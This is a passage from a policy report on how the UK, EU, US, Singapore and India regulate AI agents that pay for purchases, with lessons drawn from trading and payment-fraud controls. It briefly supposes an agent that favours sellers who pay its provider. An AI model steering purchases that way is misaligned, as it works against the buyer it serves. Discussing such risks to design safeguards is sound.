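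- principles agreed with international bodies
- a protocol for the whole economy, built with other regulators

He prefers the Open Finance route, because it would cover savings, insurance and loans as well as payments, and many firms will use the same standards. He admits it may arrive too late. Shopping agents already have two order formats and several competing ways to prove they have permission, so a financial standard that appears in a few years may have to work with whatever the card networks have chosen by then.

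The review's annex on infrastructure identifies gaps in the data that agents need. An agent that renews car insurance needs to know what the customer wants (perhaps cover for driving abroad), what insurers offer and whether the new policy started. Mills calls these goal, observation and outcome data. The UK has no shared machine-readable catalogue of financial products, so the agent's information about the market is incomplete.

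The lack of rules on identity is a bigger gap. The UK does not define an agent's identity or keep a register of companies that operate agents, so a bank cannot reliably tell a genuine agent from an impostor. Permission is also a problem. Open banking lets approved companies access a customer's bank account after the customer clicks to approve. Mills argues that this cannot work for an agent that acts over days or weeks. A bank would need to check, at the moment of payment, that the customer's permission was still valid and covered that action.

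Banks might solve part of this problem without being required to. Many companies already use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects AI systems to outside data and tools, and a bank that customers' agents cannot reach may lose business. But Mills points out that a bank could technically comply with the protocol while giving agents as little access as possible, and that the protocol lacks strong identity checks and audit standards.

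Mills's remaining recommendation is that the FCA itself use AI agents to sort firms' submissions, test evidence and look for patterns across the market. The agents could prepare actions but never take them without a person's approval. Like a card network, the FCA could then spot frauds spread across many banks. But it can see only what firms report, and an agent provider outside its regulatory perimeter reports nothing. The FCA has started with narrower tools, including an agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report market transactions.

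### The Treasury's question 15

From 14 July to 6 October 2026, the UK government consulted on rewriting its payment law. It acknowledged that the Payment Services Regulations predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents. In Question 15, it asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The government did not give its own answer and does not appear to have responded to the replies yet.

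Other parts of the consultation are more definite and could affect agents more. The government plans to hand the rules on strong customer authentication to the FCA, which could then decide, without waiting for legislation, whether a price ceiling and a list of shops count as adequate approval.

The government also intends to give licensed payment companies the right to set up a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments. It does not mention agents here, but the right could suit them well. For example, a buyer might authorise up to £150 a month for groceries, and the bank could refuse anything beyond that. Bank transfers would then have the kind of enforced limit that today exists mostly for cards.

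The UK government plans to bring stablecoins issued in the UK under payment law, and may later include those from countries whose rules it recognises. Transfers of other foreign stablecoins would stay outside that law, although separate cryptoasset rules may cover the companies involved. Most x402 payments use dollar stablecoins, so a British buyer's agent could make payments that the refund rules in payment law do not cover.

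The FCA also lets companies test products with real customers. GoCardless, which collects payments from bank accounts, joined a group of eight firms doing this in April 2026. Its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes an agent that talks to donors to Trussell, a food bank charity, and sets up recurring donations by Direct Debit. The service went live in September. GoCardless says the test validated its view that bank payments suit agents best, but it sells bank payments and gives no figures on errors or cancellations. Donors confirm the payment in the chat, so we can learn little from the test about agents that pay without confirmation.

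### Several supervisors for one chatbot

If a general-purpose chatbot pays by card and stays outside the perimeter of financial regulation, other regulators can still regulate it. The UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), which sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, they added what they expect of companies that bring such agents to the UK (DRCF, 2026).

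According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the October statement asks businesses to consider how they will disclose any commercial interest that influences an agent's recommendations. This would apply to Muse if Meta goes ahead with its plan to charge businesses when the agent helps them make a sale.

Legal 500 reports that Meta amended its consumer terms after discussions with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and agreed to a voluntary monitoring arrangement with the data protection regulator. The CMA has leverage because since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. The monitoring arrangement is weaker, since Meta could presumably withdraw from it.

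Neither regulator checks payments as a financial supervisor would. The CMA can act against misleading terms or a hidden commission, but it does not routinely test whether an agent keeps to a buyer's limit.

### The European Union

EU payment law draws the boundary in much the same place as UK law. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in November 2025 on a new payment services directive and regulation to replace the current EU law. The new rules will apply only after formal adoption and a transition period.

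The deal focuses on fraud. Banks and payment companies will have to cover customers' losses if they lack adequate fraud prevention. An online platform that leaves fraudulent content up after a warning can owe money to the bank that refunded the victim. If an agent found a fake shop through an advertisement that a platform had left up after a warning, the platform might share the loss. It is less clear whether these protections apply when only the agent was deceived.

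Mills writes that the EU is addressing the authorisation of agents through the AI Act and the new payment directive. That is generous to the AI Act, which mostly regulates AI according to its use. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as judging whether someone can afford a loan. Buying headphones is not on the list. The relevant parts start at different times:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Effect on a paying agent |
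|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Covers an agent that uses deceptive techniques to cause significant harm |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Fall on the model's developer, who must report serious incidents if the model is among the most capable |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Covers an agent that phones or writes to a shop's staff |
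| Duties for high-risk uses | Originally August 2026; in 2026 Parliament and member states both backed December 2027 | Cover an agent that assesses a person's creditworthiness |

These duties cover few of the failures a buyer is likely to meet. A "serious incident" involves harm such as death, damage to critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so nobody has to report an agent that buys the wrong headphones. The duty to disclose AI protects people, not shops' servers, so it would not have required Perplexity's browser to identify its agent to Amazon.

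### The United States

According to Mills, the US federal government prefers light regulation, state laws vary and are changing fast, and financial regulators generally rely on existing frameworks. Those include the consumer rules that divide losses on card and account payments between buyers and banks.

In 2025, Congress cancelled a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that could have brought wallets run by companies like OpenAI and Meta under the bureau's supervision. The rule, completed in November 2024, would have let the bureau routinely examine non-bank companies that handle more than 50 million consumer payments a year through payment apps or digital wallets. ChatGPT Wallet would probably have qualified at that volume, because it stores card details and passes them to shops. The bureau may not issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. It can still sue companies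 for breaking consumer finance law, but it has lost an easy way to inspect wallets before something goes wrong.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by technology companies. Its most useful precedent is a case against Apple, which had billed parents, without their consent, for purchases their children made inside apps. Apple agreed in 2014 to refund at least $32.5 million. An agent provider that charged a buyer's card for things the buyer never agreed to could face a similar complaint, though the comparison would be weaker if the buyer had signed a broad permission.

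Banking regulators rely on guidance. In June 2023 they reminded banks that using an outside company does not reduce a bank's own responsibility. This principle would apply to a bank that offers its customers another company's agent.

US states license money transmitters, which are companies that receive money in order to send it on. An agent provider that only passes a card token to a shop never receives the money, so it probably does not need a licence. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did, so a purchase by an agent can be valid without human approval.

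### Singapore and India

Singapore relies on detailed voluntary guidance. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents. It advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, and to require a person's approval at chosen points, such as before an irreversible action. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents, which a firm's board and senior managers would be expected to oversee. Payment companies still need licences under a 2019 law.

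India has tried a different approach, in which the payment system enforces many of the controls. Its instant payment network, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), links most of the country's bank accounts. In October 2025 the network's operator began a pilot with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay that let people shop through ChatGPT, initially from a few merchants such as the online grocer BigBasket.

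The pilot relies on a feature that lets a buyer reserve money for one merchant. The bank blocks the approved sum in the buyer's account, and later purchases draw on it without another approval. If a buyer reserves 2,000 rupees with a grocer, the agent can place several orders but cannot exceed that sum or spend it elsewhere. Because the buyer consents to a specific payee and maximum, the feature avoids much of the uncertainty that UK and EU lawyers see in open-ended permissions. Like a list of trusted shops, it is little help to an agent that searches the whole web.

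India's central bank also requires two-factor authentication for most digital payments, under rules that took full effect in April 2026. For recurring payments, the customer authenticates once, and the bank must give notice at least 24 hours before each charge. This resembles the idea of having an agent announce a purchase and wait in case it is cancelled. Mills says UPI is integrating with AI assistants at scale but gives no figures for payments by agents.

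### The five compared

Few of the binding rules mention agents:

| Place | Binding now | Guidance | Proposed or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Payment Services Regulations (2017), Senior Managers Regime (2016 for banks), Consumer Duty (2023) | FCA practice examples (19 October 2026), regulators' joint statement (30 October), FCA expectations (24 November) | Mills Review (July 2026), Treasury consultation (closed 6 October) |
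| EU | National payment laws under a 2015 directive, parts of the AI Act | Guidelines on the AI Act | New payment rules, duties for high-risk AI |
| US | Federal card and account rules, FTC Act, state licensing | Guidance on banks' suppliers (2023) | No general federal law on paying agents |
| Singapore | Payment Services Act (2019) | Framework for agents (January 2026) | Financial regulator's AI guidelines (proposed November 2025) |
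| India | Central bank's authentication rules (April 2026) | Central bank's advice on responsible AI | Wider use of agents on UPI |

They differ more on consent than on licensing:

| Place | Who needs a licence | When the buyer must consent | What firms must record | Who watches a general-purpose chatbot that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Firms that hold money, start transfers or read accounts | Two-factor check for many payments, with exemptions | Payment records, evidence of customer outcomes | CMA and data regulator, plus the FCA if it does a listed activity |
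| EU | Much as in the UK | Much as in the UK | Payment records, and at least six months of logs for high-risk AI | Consumer and data authorities, and the Commission for the underlying model |
| US | Banks and money transmitters | Before the payment, but with no general two-factor rule | Banks keep proof of compliance for two years | FTC, CFPB and state attorneys general, mostly after harm occurs |
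| Singapore | Providers of listed payment services | Framework advises approval before risky actions | Framework advises monitoring and logs | No dedicated supervisor |
| India | Banks and authorised payment companies | Two-factor check, once for a blocked sum | Payment data, which firms must store in India | The central bank reaches the payment companies, not the chatbot |

None of the five clearly requires the provider of an ordinary shopping agent to keep the pages the agent saw or the options it rejected, which are the records a buyer would most need after a bad choice.

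### Old law or new law?

Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that participants at a June 2026 roundtable disagreed about whether agents need new law. Several saw agents as an evolution of what the law already handles. They said that courts dealt with people who act for others long before computers, and that existing law has absorbed automated trading and documents signed by AI. Others replied that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to software, which is not a legal person.

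Both views can be right. Existing law can settle who is bound by an agent's purchases, because a court can treat the agent as the buyer's tool. It does much less to help a bank check, before it pays, what the buyer permitted. In the roundtable's example, a buyer sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. As with the £189 headphones, a refund under UK law would depend on whether the bank knew the limit, and nothing requires the agent provider to pass it on. A short rule requiring providers to tell the bank the limit would close much of this gap without any new theory of AI agents.

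Applying existing law is also faster, since a regulator can publish guidance within months. Rules written early can target the wrong product. OpenAI's first checkout opened and closed within about six months, and participants at the roundtable heard that x402 payments had fallen sharply after passing a reported 150 million transactions. A law written around either would already look dated. One participant also wanted lighter rules for new companies with few transactions, which a licensing law might otherwise shut out.

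The main difficulty with relying on old law is that financial regulators can apply it only to companies under their authority. One concern at the roundtable was that banks would then pay for compliance while the companies that build agents stayed unregulated. Trade bodies for regulated firms make the same complaint. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, which represents wealth managers, asks for "a level playing field". Her members would benefit if their rivals faced more regulation, but the argument is sound when two companies do the same thing for a customer and only one has to test whether it works.

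For now, the FCA asks AI providers for clear disclaimers about the limits of financial information from their models. The roundtable largely dismissed disclosure as a protection, arguing that people don't read or understand it. Mills found that only 40% of consumers knew they had no formal recourse after acting on a general-purpose chatbot's advice. Better disclaimers might raise that share, but they wouldn't help consumers recover their losses.

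Participants preferred protections like the Consumer Duty, and one suggested requiring agents to act in the consumer's best interests. That requirement would apply when an agent stays within budget but favours sellers who pay its provider, which spending limits don't prevent. It would be hard to enforce without records of the options the agent passed over, so keeping those records would also have to be required.

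Guidance cannot make a company test its agent's purchases or keep the evidence unless the company already has an obligation of that kind. The FCA can explain how far a price ceiling counts as consent, and the CMA can punish a provider that hides its commissions. Imposing testing and record-keeping duties on a chatbot company outside the regulatory perimeter would probably require action by Parliament, or by the Treasury under powers Parliament has already given it. No regulator has published figures on how many people already let such agents spend their money or how often they lose it, and the perimeter review that Mills recommended could collect them.

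## What do older controls on automated payments and trading show?

Rules written for agents that pay are less than a year old, and nobody has published how often agents' purchases go wrong with and without a given control. Similar controls have existed for much longer elsewhere. Brokers have used software to send orders to stock exchanges for decades, European banks have had to check the identity of many online payers since 2019, and the US and the UK have both changed who pays for certain kinds of fraud.

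These controls have been in use long enough to show failures that a short pilot would miss, which happened because criminals found ways around the controls or firms stopped testing them. But none was introduced through a controlled experiment, so the figures combine each control's effect with the effects of other changes at the time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its software kept repeating orders it had already completed.

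Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones for the exchanges, and a counter was supposed to stop the router once the customer's order was complete. According to Feldman's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the router's servers, and no colleague checked. That server still ran old code, which Knight had never retested after moving the counter within it.

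The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, found that Knight's router sent out millions of orders while handling 212 small customer orders. It made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had also sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. An AI agent could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it lost track of an order for printer cartridges and placed it thirty times.

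The US market access rule, which took effect in 2011, required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls on erroneous and duplicate orders, as the law firm WilmerHale explains. It also required controls on orders that would push the total past a preset credit or capital threshold.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) said the firm lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

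At that morning's average pace, Knight would have reached the $2 million limit in about a second. This simple calculation is strong evidence that an enforced limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss. The case is weaker evidence that the rule works, because the rule was already in force and Knight still had not connected its limit to its router.

There seems to be no study of how often such controls have stopped bad orders since then. Brokers have little reason to publish the orders they block, so the public record consists mostly of failures. In one partial failure in May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls automatically blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up warning had appeared earlier,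 but the trader could dismiss it without reading all of it, and it stopped none of the order.

### Authenticated payments in Europe

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) compares fraud rates for payments made with and without strong customer authentication, the two-factor identity check. In 2024, the fraud rate on card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) was twice as high without the check. When the seller's bank was outside the area, where the law may not require the check, the rate was three times as high without it. Fraud was still rare, at about €3.30 in every €10,000 across all card payments.

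The difference in fraud rates is an imperfect measure of the check's effect because banks do not choose at random which payments to check. They sometimes skip the check because a payment looks safe, which makes unchecked payments look better than they otherwise would. The comparison also combines online payments with payments in shops, and the fraud rate online was 13 times higher, so a different mix in the two groups could explain part of the gap. Still, checked card payments had lower fraud rates in every half-year from 2022 to 2024, and a stolen card number is less useful to a thief who also needs the owner's phone. The check probably reduces this kind of fraud, but the factor of two is only a rough guide to how much.

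Among bank transfers, by contrast, checked transfers had more fraud than unchecked ones. Banks exempt transfers that criminals rarely target, such as those between a customer's own accounts, and apply the check to larger and riskier ones. The EBA and ECB do not conclude that the check is harmful.

Lawyers have suggested several of the existing exemptions as ways for an agent to pay while the buyer is away. The fraud rates for online card payments under each exemption give a first idea of the risk:

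| Why the bank skipped the check | Fraud by value, first half of 2024 | Second half | Similar arrangement for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer had listed the shop as trusted | 0.03% | 0.02% | Agent reorders from approved shops |
| The bank's analysis rated the payment low-risk | 0.09% | 0.08% | Bank scores each of the agent's purchases |
| The amount was small | 0.10% | 0.11% | Agent makes small purchases freely |
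| The payment was one of a regular series | 0.14% | 0.13% | Agent renews a subscription |
| The shop started the payment under an earlier agreement | 0.15% | 0.12% | Buyer authenticates once and the agent pays later |

The average fraud rate for all online card payments was 0.091%. The exemption for trusted shops looks safest, but its fraud rate was 0.19% as recently as late 2022, so the advantage may not last. These figures are for human shoppers, and an agent might use the same exemption for quite different purchases.

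Meanwhile, criminals have been tricking more customers into approving payments themselves, for example by posing as their bank. This kind of fraud rose from about €1.3 billion in 2023 to €1.85 billion in 2024, or from 65% to 74% of the value of transfer fraud. Other transfer fraud fell slightly, and the total rose by 24% to €2.5 billion. The authentication check does not stop this kind of fraud, because the genuine account holder passes it. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud, compared with 38% for card fraud.

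The check could plausibly have pushed criminals from stealing credentials to deceiving people. The EBA (2025) describes it as effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, while newer types grow. But these figures can't establish how much of the growth this shift explains, because they begin in 2022, after banks had introduced the check, and there is no earlier period to compare. Instant transfers, which give victims less time to change their minds, also spread over the same years.

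### Who pays for a cloned card

In October 2015 the US card networks began charging counterfeit losses in shops to whichever side, the card issuer or the retailer, had not adopted chip cards. Both spent millions on new cards and terminals before the deadline, according to the Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015).

The change seems to have spread the technology very effectively. Chip payments rose from under 5% of in-person payments on credit and ordinary debit cards in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, the Kansas City Fed reports. *Credit Card Counterfeit Fraud Plumets After EMV Settles in US Market* (Riley, 2018) describes years of earlier resistance from issuers, who trusted their own fraud scoring, and merchants, who objected to the cost. Their rapid adoption after the deadline is fairly good evidence that the threat of losses changed their behavior.

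The effect on fraud is much less clear. Riley reported Visa's early claims of success, but Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, studied a large group of debit payments, those on networks that send separate messages for approval and settlement, and found that the rate of counterfeit fraud had not declined. The overall rate of in-person fraud had gone up. The rule shifted losses on these payments from issuers, who lost less per dollar spent, to merchants and cardholders, who lost more.

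This may be partly because US cards kept their magnetic stripes, which criminals could still copy and use. The networks also softened the rule. From July 2016 Visa stopped issuers from passing on counterfeit losses to merchants for payments under $25, and later limited issuers to ten such claims per card. The Fraud Practice's *Visa and American Express Temporarily Ease EMV Chargeback Liability for Merchants* (2016) reports Visa's estimate that these changes would remove 40% of merchants' counterfeit chargebacks but only 15% of their counterfeit losses.

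Researchers also disagree about whether criminals moved online. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) noted that the overall rate of online card fraud had risen over the period, but a later Kansas City Fed briefing (2025) found no significant rise for ordinary debit cards after 2015. The whole country switched to chip cards at the same time, so researchers can only compare fraud before and after the switch. This comparison shows that fraud did not fall in the group Hayashi and colleagues studied, but not what would have happened without chips.

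### Britain's duty to refund scam victims

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost equally. In 2023, when an earlier voluntary code was in place, its members refunded 68% of losses and other firms refunded 17%.

Victims recover more than before. In the duty's first 18 months, they got back 88% of the money in the claims it covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the duty. Including scams outside the duty, the share rose from 54% to 65%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned.

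The duty may also have prevented scams, which matters more for agents because it would mean that making a company pay for losses leads it to stop them. Frontier compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the duty, counting each scam on the date it happened and adjusting for a yearly summer peak. Losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. They also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million that customers sent, so lower payment activity does not explain the drop.

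The duty applied to every bank at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison and instead checked whether the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some not at all. This is what we would expect if the duty worked, although a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Interviews also support the view that the duty caused the improvement. One firm that had not previously refunded victims called the duty "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

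Frontier Economics notes that in October 2024 more firms also began to check that the name a customer enters matches the receiving account, and a new law gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments. The largest banks already had the name check, so it probably explains only a little of the fall. Scammers also gained better AI tools over the same period, which would have pushed losses up. The duty probably reduced scams, but £73 million is a rough estimate of how much.

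The benefits shrink once costs and displacement come in:

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams, as measured | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention, claims and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| Similar fall assumed for scams that victims report late | +18 |
| Rise in scams that send money abroad, if the duty caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit | −4 to +8 |

Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive, because scams would have grown without the duty. The duty does not cover money sent abroad, and stakeholders told Frontier that fraudsters had shifted toward payments outside the duty's scope.

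Figures from the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), are less encouraging, with losses up 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Most of this conflict arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment fraud can take more than a year to realise what happened, so many of the 2025 claims concern scams from before the duty. This delay explains less of the rise in the first half of 2026, when losses grew another 22%, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses as fraud ‘remains one of biggest threats’* (2026). The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) puts the rise in purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that don't exist, at 24%, and buyers usually notice these scams within weeks. UK Finance counts more kinds of payment than the duty covers, but the early fall in losses may be wearing off.

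Refunds do not seem to have made customers careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and only 0.5% by value because they had established that the customer was lying, though some firms suspect more lying than they can prove. Only 24% of consumers knew about firms' duty to refund in January 2025, so it is too early to say whether people will behave the same way once they all expect a refund.

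### How much carries over to agents

Of the older controls, limits carry over best to AI agents. Software that adds up an agent's spending can stop the thirtieth box of cartridges whatever the agent's reason for ordering it, just as a working limit would have stopped Knight's router. Updates can also make a safe system dangerous. At Knight, a harmless piece of old code became dangerous when the firm changed the software around it. Similarly, Bankr left a block on Grok's messages out of a new version of its agent. Agent providers replace their models several times a year and need to retest their own limits each time, while a limit that the card issuer applies stays in place.

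Knight's router should have bought the number of shares the customer ordered, and a program could count them. An agent that pays $141 for wired headphones has bought one pair, under budget, from a real shop, so running totals and trading controls will not flag the purchase even if it was a poor choice.

Authentication has a similar gap. It would help against a thief who steals an agent's credentials and buys a $900 laptop, but it does nothing when a genuine agent misreads its buyer's request and little when a fake shop deceives the agent. A deceived agent is in much the same position as the European customers who authenticated properly and sent their money to a criminal. If credentials become hard to steal, criminals will probably put more effort into misleading agents, as they seem to have done with people. Nobody is trying to get honest misreadings past a control, so a check that catches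 80% of them this year may well catch a similar share next year, at least until the model changes.

The results on liability support making agent providers pay for some errors. American shops bought chip readers and British firms built new fraud controls when they became liable for the losses. But in both cases, the liable party could buy or build something known to help. An agent provider can likewise enforce a clear price limit, but nobody sells a control that ensures a purchase meets a vague requirement such as "good for running". Liability for that kind of mistake might therefore mostly lead to refunds, higher fees and more questions to the buyer.

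The UK evidence also doesn't cover the difficult cases for agents. The duty to refund excludes disputes about the quality or delivery of goods, so it would not cover unsuitable headphones from an honest seller, whether the buyer or an agent ordered them. Even when a purchase is covered, firms may deduct up to £100 from the refund, so someone who lost £141 to a fake shop could get back only £41.

The low rate of proven false claims may not carry over to agents' purchases either. A bank that investigates a scam can look at the account that received the money. If a buyer says the agent should have known they wanted wireless headphones, the bank has only the buyer's word and whatever records the provider kept. Banks also learn from their mistakes because victims report them, and UK customers made about 438,000 claims in 18 months. A provider that pays only for the errors buyers notice has little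 reason to fix the ones they miss, such as passing over a better pair.

Card networks could produce better evidence than any of these cases provides. A network that required providers to refund purchases above a stated limit could apply the rule to them in random order over a year and compare error rates between providers already covered and those not yet covered. The UK regulator could not make that comparison because its duty applied to every firm from the same day.
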